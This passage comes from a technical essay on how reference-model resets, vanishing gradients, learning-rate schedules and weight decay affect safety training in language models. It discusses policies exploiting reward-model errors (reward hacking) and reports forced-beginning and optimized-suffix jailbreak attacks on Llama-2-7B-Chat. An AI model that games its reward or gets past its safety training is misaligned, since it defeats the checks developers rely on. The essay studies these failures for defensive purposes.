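$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

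The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Now suppose that developers train to this optimum, make it the new reference and repeat. Writing $\pi_0$ for the original model, the first two rounds give

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta},$$

and after $i$ rounds

$$\pi_i \propto \pi_0\,e^{ir/\beta} = \pi_0\,e^{r/(\beta/i)} .$$

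Training for $i$ complete rounds with KL coefficient $\beta$, and resetting the reference model between rounds, leads to the same policy as one round against the original model with coefficient $\beta/i$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues derive this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. To reach the same policy as a single round at $\beta$, developers would have to use $i\beta$ in every round.

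As the number of rounds grows, the original model's preferences have less and less influence on the policy, which concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) likewise says that training optimizes the KL-regularized objective when the reference is fixed. If the reference is updated at every iteration, training optimizes reward without regularization, although each iteration can still move the policy only a limited distance.

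Suppose the original model gives some response 1% of the time, that response earns 1 more reward than any alternative, and $\beta=0.5$. Each complete round multiplies the odds of this response by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

| Complete rounds | Probability of the response | KL to the current reference (nats) | KL to the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
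| 2 | 35.5% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 96.8% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

With resets, the response becomes almost certain by the fourth round, whereas the best policy under a fixed reference would keep its probability at 6.9% however long training continued. An engineer who watches only the divergence from the current reference sees it fall from 0.42 to 0.12 nats in that round, while the divergence from the original model is still growing. Adding up the four rounds' readings also underestimates the divergence from the original model, because they total less than 1 nat and the true figure is 4.3.

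Resetting the reference model also makes the penalty discourage a return to the original behaviour. In round four, the reference gives the response 80.3% of the time. Training the policy from there to 96.8% produces a divergence of 0.12 nats, while returning it to 1% would produce 1.55 nats. If the developers then discovered that the response was a reward hack and corrected the reward, the penalty would slow the recovery.

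A strict KL limit in every round would still bound the change over the whole run, because a response's probability can change by at most the sum of the largest changes allowed in each round. But this bound loosens quickly. A limit of 0.02 nats allows a change of up to 10 percentage points per round, so after ten rounds the bound reaches 100 points and rules out nothing. Keeping the total change within 10 points over R1-Zero's 26 rounds would require a limit of about 0.00003 nats per round.

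### Rounds that stop before the optimum

Real rounds stop short of the optimum, often far short. At DeepSeek's coefficient, a round that reached the optimum would multiply the odds of a response with a reward advantage of 1 by $e^{1000}$, which no run of 400 steps does. When a round stops that early, how far the policy moves depends mostly on the learning rate, the number of steps and the strength of the reward signal. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so the formula $\beta/i$ shows the direction of the effect in such runs but doesn't predict its size.

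Stopping each round early slows the drift but does not limit its total size. If each round in the example moved the log-odds only half as far, the response's probability would still reach 35.5% after four rounds and 96.8% after eight.

A falling learning rate can limit how far the policy moves from the original model, even when the reference is replaced. On their dialogue data, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for about 1,256 steps with a short warmup and a linear decline, and in many runs they replaced the reference every 512 steps. If the learning rate declined to zero, the first round accounted for about 62% of the learning rate summed over all steps, the second for 34% and the last for only 4%. The NVIDIA team kept their learning rate constant, so their later rounds could move the policy as far as the early ones. With a constant rate, the final distance from the original model depends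 largely on when the developers stop training.

### Resets can improve true quality

If a reset only weakened the penalty, developers could get the same result with a smaller coefficient. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of summaries, trained a smaller reward model on these labels, and then trained the policy against the smaller model with GRPO. Because the policy was not trained directly against the gold model, they could use the gold model's scores to check whether a rising reward meant better summaries.

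They reset the reference model every 200 steps and tuned the KL coefficient separately for runs with and without resets. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

| Starting model | Supervised training only | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
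| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets brought large gains for three of the four models and none for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already did best without them.

On the smaller Pythia model, no lower fixed coefficient did as well as the resets. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$, which has the same optimum as resetting if every round reaches its own optimum. This annealed penalty did better than a constant one but worse than resetting. They also compared resets at $\beta=0.3$ with a fixed reference at $\beta=0.06$, which should have roughly the same optimum after about five rounds. By then, the training reward model's scores were similar, but the gold model's scores were much higher with resets.

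These results count against the NVIDIA team's explanation, since a smaller coefficient should also stop the KL term from dominating. They don't refute it for NVIDIA's own run, where the coefficient was hundreds of times smaller and programs checked most of the answers.

A second test, on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset with the language model GPT-4.1 nano as judge, was less favourable to resets. At 0.5 billion parameters, resets scored 17.4% and an ordinary KL penalty scored 16.9%. The scores were 27.1% and 27.6% at 1.5 billion, and 49.2% and 52.8% at 3 billion. These runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps and often stopped earlier, so they included only a few resets. In repeats of the whole procedure with other random seeds for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets clearly outperformed the ordinary penalty only in the run with the most accurate reward model.

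The evidence for Trust Region DPO is mixed as well. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that hard updates raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model from 18.2% to 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following with GPT-4 as judge. They also compared smaller models on 150 provocative prompts, at equal divergence from the original model. GPT-4 rated replies from the models trained with resets higher on qualities that included harmlessness.

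Trust Region DPO's results depended on how often it updated the reference model. In dialogue training with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, updating every 1,024 steps won 43% of comparisons with plain DPO and lost 35%, while updating every 64 steps won 30% and lost 51%. Ackermann and colleagues found that Trust Region DPO changed win rates on the Reddit summaries by less than two percentage points. They suggest that DPO benefits less from reference updates because it has no separate reward model with errors to exploit.

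### Flatter optima and the reward model's accuracy

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains from GRPO resets to the kind of optimum that training reaches in each round. An optimum is *flat* if small changes to the weights barely lower the reward, and *sharp* if they lower it a lot. They argue that sharp optima often come from errors in the reward model. If two responses are almost the same, their true quality should be similar, so a large difference in their scores means the reward model is probably wrong.

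They turn this into a lower bound. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses can differ by at most $d$, and let $P$ be the probability that two responses sampled from the policy are similar but have scores more than $K$ apart, with $K>d$. Then the reward model's average loss on the policy's responses exceeds the lowest possible value by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(d)\big)^2\,P .$$

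With $d=0.2$, $K=2$ and $P=0.1$, the excess is at least 0.022. A policy at a flatter optimum produces fewer such pairs, which lowers this bound.

The measurements fit the argument. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. The size of the gradient fell much only after that, and the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error on the policy's current responses fell with it. The next round therefore started in a region where the reward model was more reliable, and the new reference kept the policy close to that region. An annealed penalty that keeps the original model as its reference can't do this. Longer rounds generally worked better, as the explanation predicts, but they required more computation.

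The theory is less well supported than the measurements. It assumes that responses are normally distributed points in a continuous space, although language models produce discrete text, and it requires a measure of similarity between responses that is hard to define. It also doesn't rule out optima that are flat but wrong. If a reward model overrates a broad class of responses, a flat optimum there would look like a good one, and each reset would anchor the policy to it more firmly.

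### Closeness to the original model and a reliable reward

Resetting the reference model may keep the reward model accurate even when the policy is far from the original model. The best evidence for this comes from experiments with learned reward models and policies of at most 2.8 billion parameters. It doesn't apply directly to R1-Zero or the NVIDIA model, whose rewards came from programs that checked the answers.

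In any case, the policy is no longer kept close to the original model, so every argument that relies on that closeness fails. How much this matters depends on how good the original was. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward hacking, warns that a KL penalty ties the policy to the original model's mix of genuine solutions and hacks. In one of its experiments, raising the coefficient to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty kept training from reaching a better mix. A team that starts from a carefully safety-trained model loses more if it lets the model drift.

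Replacing the reference model is a deliberate design choice, and DeepSeek and NVIDIA both disclosed it. But someone who sees only a log of the KL divergence could easily mistake low values for closeness to the original model. A team can avoid this mistake by saving a copy of the original model and measuring the divergence from it on a fixed set of prompts before each replacement.

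## Training signals that shrink to zero

Gorbatovski and colleagues replaced the reference model partly because the DPO loss flattens during training, so each preference pair changes the policy less as training continues. Arguments for safety training usually assume that it can still change the model, either to remove remaining faults or to correct ones that other training has brought back. An update is roughly the learning rate times the gradient, so this assumption fails when either is close to zero.

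If the model's behaviour gets worse, a vanished gradient from the relevant examples often grows again, provided those examples are still in the training data. The learning rate, by contrast, follows its schedule regardless of how the model behaves.

### Saturation in direct preference optimization

In DPO, the *margin* of a preference pair is $z=\beta h$, where $h$ is the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

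$$-\sigma(-z)\,\nabla z .$$

The weight $\sigma(-z)$ falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, uses this weight so that pairs count more when the policy orders them wrongly, and reports that the language model can degenerate without it.

AdamW rescales the gradient, so training doesn't stop when the weights of all pairs shrink together. The danger is that safety pairs saturate before the others. Suppose a batch has 90 helpfulness pairs at a margin of 0.5 and 10 safety pairs at a margin of 5. The safety pairs make up a tenth of the batch but only 0.2% of the total weight, so the helpfulness pairs largely determine the direction of the update.

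In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the saturation in training runs and found it modest on average. A related quantity, $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$, fell from 0.250 in the first 83 steps to an average of 0.237 afterwards, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.39. The overall gradient tripled over the same period because $\nabla z$ grew by more than the weight shrank.

Averaging margins can hide saturated pairs. Qu and colleagues compute the weight from the mean margin of each batch. If half the pairs have a margin of −1 and half have a margin of 5, the mean is 2, which gives a weight of 0.12, but the actual weights are 0.73 for the first half and 0.007 for the second. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the same point about its own diagnostic and computes the weight for each pair before averaging.

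Qu and colleagues address this with a controller that adjusts $\beta$ to hold the margin near a target, such as 0.4, where the weight is 0.40. On AlpacaEval 2, the controller raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.2% to 22.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 17.2% to 22.1% for a Qwen model of similar size. Preset schedules for $\beta$ reached at most 20.3% on the Llama model, so reacting to the measured margin seems to matter.

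The controller keeps the training signal from shrinking to zero by lowering $\beta$ as the gap $h$ widens. With a target of 0.4, $\beta$ is 0.04 at a gap of 10 nats and 0.01 at 40 nats. Lowering $\beta$ also loosens the constraint that is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reduces the gradient pushing down rejected responses that are already very unlikely, and keeps $\beta$ fixed. This slows the growth of the margin, most clearly where ordinary DPO saturates heavily.

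A very small $\beta$ can also stop training before it starts. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that the gradient with respect to $h$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, so $\beta$ scales the updates as well as setting the preferred distance from the reference. Suppose that updates become negligible when this number falls below some tolerance $\tau$. Training then stops at

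$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right),$$

and if $\beta\le 2\tau$ it never gets going. The tolerance covers gradient noise, the finite length of the run and the decay of the learning rate, so a lower learning rate makes more pairs ineffective.

Kruzhilov tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model using plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale updates as Adam does. The KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 nats per token at $\beta=0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$, but at much smaller values of $\beta$ the policy hardly moved. AdamW partly masks the effect. The loss is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved because it depends only on the product $\beta h$, and runs with nearly identical loss curves differed several-fold in KL divergence.

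### Groups whose rewards are all equal

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. If all rewards are equal, the formula is zero divided by zero, and programs set the advantages to zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

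For rewards of 0 or 1, a group of $G$ responses is *silent* in this way with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

where $p$ is the chance that a response is good. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when $k$ of the responses are good, the update is the difference between the average gradient directions of the good and bad responses, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This multiplier is 0.5 for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. The table applies both formulas to a safety fault in groups of 16.

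| How often the fault occurs | Silent groups | Average multiplier, relative to a fault rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 100% |
| 10% | 19% | 53% |
| 1% | 85% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.8% |

When a rare fault does appear, GRPO penalizes it heavily. A single bad response among 16 gets an advantage of about −3.9, compared with −1 for a bad response in an evenly split group. Training therefore corrects rare faults with occasional large updates, separated by long stretches when nothing opposes the fault.

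Silent groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick analyzed 215,608 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of the problems would produce no signal with groups of 8, and 32% would produce none with groups of 16. The model solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none, and larger groups would not help with those. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter, the share of silent groups rose towards 100% as training succeeded.

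When all responses in a group get the same reward, the model can still change. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the KL penalty then remains in the GRPO objective for that prompt. If the reference model shows a fault more often than the policy does, the penalty pushes the policy back toward the fault. For a fault that appears in 1% of responses, no reward signal counters this push in 85% of groups. Updates from other prompts also change the shared weights, and weight decay keeps shrinking them.

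Combined rewards cause a less visible problem. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a diversity reward to an accuracy reward, and notes that when accuracy is the same across a group, the diversity term supplies all the variation. There, the term is meant to keep the gradient from vanishing. But suppose a team adds a style bonus of 0.01 to a safety reward of 1. If all 16 responses are safe and half of them earn the bonus, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the responses had been unsafe. The size of the gradient looks normal, but the gradient comes entirely from differences in style, not safety.

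*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several methods for dealing with silent groups. DAPO discards these groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full. GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them, which saves computation but creates no new signal. RL-ZVP builds non-zero advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token. MT-GRPO addresses training on several tasks at once, where some tasks produce silent groups much more often than others. It keeps the intended proportions of tasks in each batch and gives more weight to lagging tasks, which substantially improved results on the worst task.

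In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO was the fastest of three methods at improving the hardest quarter of prompts, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. GRPO brought those prompts to a success rate of 99% and Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, to 88%. Rare safety faults require many more samples. Finding one mixed group takes about 108 responses on average if the fault occurs 1% of the time and about 1,000 if it occurs 0.1% of the time. DAPO's filter can also remove most safety prompts from the batch without anyone deciding to train less on safety, so a team that uses it needs something like MT-GRPO's fixed proportions.

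### A reward that hardly varies under the policy

Larger groups can't solve the problem completely, because the gradient can vanish even with unlimited samples. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for a prompt $x$ with average reward $V(x)$,

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{std}(r)^{2/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the weights affect the model's scores for each token, and $\mathrm{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own responses. The right-hand side does not include the average reward, so a model that gives equally bad responses nearly every time has as small a gradient as a model with nothing left to learn.

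The bound is loose for rare behaviour. With rewards of 0 and 1, reducing a fault's probability $p$ from 50% to 0.1% lowers the bound only about sixfold. In the simplest case, where one parameter sets the odds of the fault, the gradient is $p(1-p)$ and falls 250-fold. The theorem matters because it applies to any language model that turns scores into probabilities with a standard softmax. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for PPO.

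The training signal is likely to shrink to zero when developers try to reverse an existing behaviour, as they do in much of safety training. If a model flatters users in every response, reinforcement learning has no better response to reinforce.

In experiments with two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, three of seven text datasets contained many prompts whose reward was low and nearly constant. Reinforcement learning had little effect on their reward. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the spread of a prompt's reward before training had a correlation of 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed its average reward. The correlation was only 0.05 for supervised training on correct answers.

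Poor exploration could also explain this, since a model that never samples a good answer can't learn from it. To rule that out, exact gradients were computed on classification tasks with few enough possible answers to make this feasible. Each model was first trained to spread its probability over several labels, and then a single label was rewarded. Reinforcement learning succeeded when that label was among the earlier ones. Otherwise it progressed very slowly, even with exact gradients, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. In a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{std}(r)^2$, while the time for supervised training grows only as the logarithm of $1/\mathrm{std}(r)$.

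On NarrativeQA, the default settings gave an average training reward of 0.101, and the obvious fixes lowered it. Learning rates 10 to 1,000 times higher gave at most 0.053, because they amplify the gradients of all prompts, so the near-zero gradients stay just as small relative to the rest. More random sampling gave at most 0.077. A short supervised phase beforehand raised the reward to 0.537. Running only 40% of the supervised steps on 1% of the prompts still gave 96% of the reward achieved with the full phase.

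Most current recipes begin with supervised training, so the failure is less likely at the start of reinforcement learning than these experiments suggest. The models were also small, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. The theorem still applies to any behaviour that the supervised examples did not affect.

### Convergence proofs and the loss of entropy

Theorists have proved that policy gradient methods find the best policy in simple settings, but the speed they guarantee depends on how likely the best response remains. Suppose the policy chooses among a fixed set of responses and has one adjustable score $\theta_a$ for each. With $J$ as the average reward,

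$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-J\big).$$

Let $a^*$ be the best response and $\Delta = r(a^*)-J$ the shortfall in reward. The gradient is at least $\pi(a^*)\,\Delta$ in length. If $\pi(a^*)$ never falls below some $c>0$ and the steps are small, then after an accumulated learning rate of $T$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{c^2\,T}.$$

The bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 once $T$ reaches 400 if $c=0.5$, but only once $T$ reaches 100 million if $c=0.001$. If the probability can approach zero, there is no guarantee. If the learning rate falls to zero, $T$ stops growing and the bound stops improving.

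Mei and colleagues proved in 2020 that with exact gradients, the best response's probability stays above zero in this setting. But language model training relies on samples, so a good response that is never sampled gets no direct credit. Updates from other responses can still make it more or less likely, because the same weights determine the probability of every response.

*Entropy*, $-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)$, measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It is 0.69 nats for two equally likely responses and 0.06 nats when one of them has a probability of 99%. The gradient formula shows why reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy. Suppose two responses both earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, while a third earns nothing and has a probability of 0.1. The average reward is 0.9, so the first response's score rises at a rate of 0.06 and the second's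 at 0.03, which widens the gap between their probabilities even though they earn the same reward.

PPO's clipping can add to this. With the usual setting, a token that starts at 1% probability stops receiving gradient once it reaches 1.2% within a batch, while a token that starts at 80% can rise to 96%. DAPO raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can gain more probability.

If this process goes far enough, nearly all responses to a prompt become the same, and so do their rewards. Razin and colleagues considered this outcome unlikely for language models, whose output is rarely close to deterministic. But rewards can be constant even when the wording varies. In Bay and Yearick's data, the Llama model got the same result in all 64 attempts on 11% of problems. An entropy bonus, a common defence, can therefore keep the wording varied without making the rewards vary. On NarrativeQA, Razin and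 colleagues found that such bonuses lowered the average reward from 0.101 to 0.080 or less.

### Good data at a low learning rate

A learning rate near zero can effectively end safety training even when the gradient is large. The table shows how much of the learning rate, summed over all steps excluding warmup, remains for the end of a run.

| Schedule | Last 20% of steps | Last 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|
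| Constant | 20% | 10% |
| Constant, then linear to zero over the last 10% | 16% | 5.3% |
| Cosine to 10% of the peak | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Linear to zero | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Cosine to zero | 1.3% | 0.16% |

Under cosine decay to zero, an example in the last tenth of the run has on average about a sixtieth of the influence it would have at a constant rate. This matters because developers often save their best data for the end, when the model has less time to forget it.

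In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from worst to best by an automatic quality score. At a constant learning rate, sorting clearly lowered the loss on high-quality text. This advantage shrank as they made the learning-rate decay longer or deeper, and eventually became negligible.

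Their remedies keep the learning rate higher while the model trains on the good data. Sorted data did best with a final rate about a third of the peak, and randomly ordered data with a final rate near zero. They also kept the rate constant and averaged the last six saved models, which reduces noise much as a low rate does. With averaging, sorting raised the mean benchmark score from 49.9 to 51.0. Under a schedule that held the rate constant and then decayed it, sorting had lowered the score from 50.6 to 50.3.

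*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a similar result for maths data, from more than 250 experiments that added a fixed amount of maths text to the training of a model already trained on web text. Introducing the maths early and mixing it with web text gave a lower maths loss when the learning rate fell throughout, but saving the maths for the end gave a lower loss when the rate was constant. In all 19 comparisons of when to start lowering the rate, the best choice was to keep it high until well after the maths was introduced, then lower it over the last 10% to 40% of the period in which the model saw maths.

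The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers added more curated data in the last 10% of training. This gave the best result of four runs when the learning rate had been constant until then, but under cosine decay it did slightly worse than not adding the data. The developers suspect that the learning rate in the cosine run was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new data. Both schedules ended at a tenth of the peak rate, so the last 10% of steps would account for about 6% of the learning rate summed over training with the constant schedule and 2% with cosine decay.

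Placing data early has a drawback too, because later updates and weight decay gradually erase what the model learned from it. The best position is therefore often late but not last. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes how to find it by measuring the finished model's loss on each batch it saw during training. In tests that placed the same high-quality data in a different tenth of each run, the best place was where this loss was lowest. When the learning rate falls in steps, that can be well before the end. Bergsma and colleagues, who recommend linear decay to zero, likewise found the lowest loss slightly before the final phase and caution against putting the best data at the very end.

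### When to introduce safety data

None of these experiments used safety data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that did, using 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of examples of refusals, harmful web text rewritten to explain the dangers and, in some models, a special marker on harmful passages. Models began receiving this data at the start of training, after 20% of it or after 60%. A fourth model saw only safe text and none of the safety data.

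With ordinary sampling, the models that got the data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the model that never got it was the least safe before any further training. After fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, starting at 20% worked best. Starting at the beginning worked best with a search method that drops continuations likely to lead to the harmful-content marker, plausibly because this method needs a strong association between the marker and harmful text, which takes more training to build.

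These results hardly test whether late safety data is wasted. The researchers used one learning-rate schedule throughout. Even under cosine decay to zero, the part of training after the 60% mark would have had about 10% of the accumulated learning rate, some sixty times as much as the last tenth of training. Models given safety data earlier were also trained on more of it. Sam and colleagues note that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, so timing itself probably matters. A direct test would fix the amount of safety data and vary both its position and the schedule, as the maths experiments did.

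Most safety training happens after pretraining, in stages with their own schedules, and the same arithmetic applies within each stage. If a 1,000-step fine-tuning run uses cosine decay to zero and the safety examples come only in the last 100 steps, those steps account for 0.16% of the learning rate summed over the run. Shuffling the safety examples throughout the run prevents this.

The pretraining schedule can also affect how well later stages work. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with constant and decaying learning rates, then fine-tuned each model at the learning rate that suited it best. The table compares the constant rate with the best decaying schedule, in percentage points of average benchmark score.

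| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |

Choosing a pretraining schedule by the scores before fine-tuning would have selected the model that performed worse afterward. Yano and colleagues found that learning-rate decay leaves a model in a sharper optimum, which they think makes it harder to adapt. Their final benchmarks covered instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness, so it is unknown whether safety training benefits in the same way. A model that adapts more easily might also lose its safety training more easily.

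### A vanished gradient or a learned lesson

Often a gradient vanishes because the model has already learned the behavior shown in the examples. If every response to a safety prompt is good, the rewards should be equal, and forcing further updates could encourage reward hacking. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, low reward variation did no harm on a dataset of film reviews, because most prompts with low variation already had a high average reward.

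Low reward variation therefore has to be interpreted alongside the average reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a useful monitor, the share of prompts whose rewards vary within their group. A safety team would need to compute it from the safety reward alone, so that a style bonus can't inflate it, and count all-safe and all-unsafe groups separately. All-unsafe groups need supervised examples because they contain no safe responses for reinforcement learning to reward.

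Groups in which every response is safe are harder to judge. After sixteen safe responses in a row, the rate of unsafe responses could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 consecutive safe responses. Pooling prompts makes this practical, but the result describes only the average over those prompts.

In DPO, the margin can be large even when the preferred response has become less likely. At $\beta=0.1$, the log-probability of the preferred response could fall by 10 nats while that of the rejected response falls by 60. The margin would then be 5, and the pair would have almost no weight in the gradient, although the preferred response would be 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model. Sampling new responses and grading them would reveal this drop.

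Some evidence suggests that preference pairs a model appears to have learned are still useful for training. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a loss function that sets the gradient to zero once a pair's loss falls below a threshold. It did consistently worse than DPO, which the paper attributes to no longer training on easy pairs, which small models need for basic skills. The new loss function also included other design choices, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

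A model may also apply what it learned only in the situations that training covered. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, argues that the safety signal weakens along each response, so training changes the first few tokens much more than later ones. In an aligned Llama model, the divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later on. The paper attributes this to how gradients pass through long sequences. Part of the reason may simply be that once a response begins with a refusal, even the base model can predict how it continues, so little is left to learn.

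Attackers exploit the gap by forcing a response to begin with harmful text, which ordinary safety training rarely includes. Bach and colleagues added a penalty on tokens that the base model still prefers in such contexts. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this reduced the success rate of forced-beginning attacks from 23% to 0.5% and that of attacks with optimized suffixes from 51% to 0.4%. Before the penalty was added, the model still had much to learn about contexts that its original training seldom reached.

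A team can check whether the learning rate schedule ended safety training early by measuring the gradient on held-out safety examples before the optimizer multiplies it by the rate. A large, consistent gradient late in the run suggests unfinished learning. A more direct test is to train two copies of the model for a few hundred steps at an earlier, higher rate, one on safety data and the other on ordinary data. The second copy is a control, because raising the rate can change safety scores by itself. If only the copy trained on safety data improves on new safety prompts, the schedule stopped the safety training too soon.

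## Frozen weights that weight decay keeps moving

Weight decay can move weights that developers want to keep frozen, whereas a learning rate near zero can leave a model unable to change when it should. The best-documented case of frozen weights moving is the vocabulary extension at Gnani.AI, where they drifted by 4% and the model's English collapsed in the same run.

### The vocabulary extension at Gnani.AI

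Raj and colleagues started from an NVIDIA model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and added 32,000 more for eight Indian languages. Each token has one row of numbers in the model's input matrix and another in its output matrix. The model uses the output row to score that token as a possible next token. They set each new row to the average of the rows for the old tokens that used to spell the same text. They then briefly trained the new rows while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

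The old rows are awkward to freeze because they share the same two matrices with the new rows. Training software can exclude a whole matrix from the optimizer, but not some of its rows, so the engineers zeroed the gradients of the old rows instead.

They tracked English skill with HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. Random guessing scores about 25%.

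| Version of the model | HellaSwag |
|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% |
| After adding the new rows, before training them | 71.5% |
| Trained with the leak | 34.0% |
| Trained only on text in Indian languages | 50.0% |
| Trained on 90% Indian-language and 10% English text | 79.0% |

The fix was to save a copy of the old rows before each optimizer step and restore it right after. The training program also compared the rows with the originals bit for bit. Raj and colleagues say the 4% drift was enough to bring performance on HellaSwag close to random, but their scores don't isolate its effect.

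The first 7.5 points of the drop came when the new rows were added to the model, before any training. One new token, a faulty combination of a space and a line break, also had a bad starting row and appeared in a lot of English text. The engineers made it unreachable, but they don't report how much the token had lowered each score.

The choice of training text mattered too. Raising one token's score lowers the probability of all the others, so without English text in the mix, no training signal keeps the new output rows from taking probability away from English words. The run without English scored only 50.0%, apparently with the leak already closed. Raj and colleagues don't specify which text the leaking run used. The leak accounts for about 16 points if that run also had no English text, or about 45 if it used the mix with English.

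Even 16 points seems a lot for a uniform 4% shrinkage. Multiplying every old output row by 0.96 leaves the old tokens in the same order for a given internal state. If two tokens score 20 and 18, the first is 7.4 times as likely as the second before the shrinkage and 6.8 times as likely afterwards. The new rows don't shrink, so new tokens become somewhat more likely relative to old ones, and the smaller input rows also change the internal state slightly. Multiplying the old rows of the 71.5% model by 0.96 and rerunning HellaSwag would be a quick test.

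### How fast a frozen weight shrinks

If a weight's gradient is zero from the first step, AdamW's running averages for it stay at zero and only the decay term acts. Each step multiplies the weight by $1-\eta_t\lambda$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. After $T$ steps,

$$\theta_T = \theta_0\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda)\;\approx\;\theta_0\,\exp\!\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\Big).$$

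The approximation is accurate because $\log(1-x) \approx -x$ when $x$ is tiny, and here $\eta_t\lambda$ is at most about 0.00001. The shrinkage therefore depends only on the decay coefficient and the accumulated learning rate.

For the Gnani.AI run, a peak learning rate of 0.0001, an average of half the peak and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 give an exponent of 0.04 over 8,000 steps. This would shrink the weights by 3.9%, very close to the reported drift. Of these values, the team reported only the peak rate and the number of steps for this stage. The coefficient of 0.1 comes from their later supervised fine-tuning. They used 0.01 for reinforcement learning, which would give a drift of only 0.4% here. Keeping the learning rate constant at its peak with a coefficient of 0.1 would give 7.7%. The match supports weight decay as the cause, but a constant rate with a coefficient of 0.05 would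 fit just as well.

The table applies the formula to runs of different lengths, with a coefficient of 0.1 throughout.

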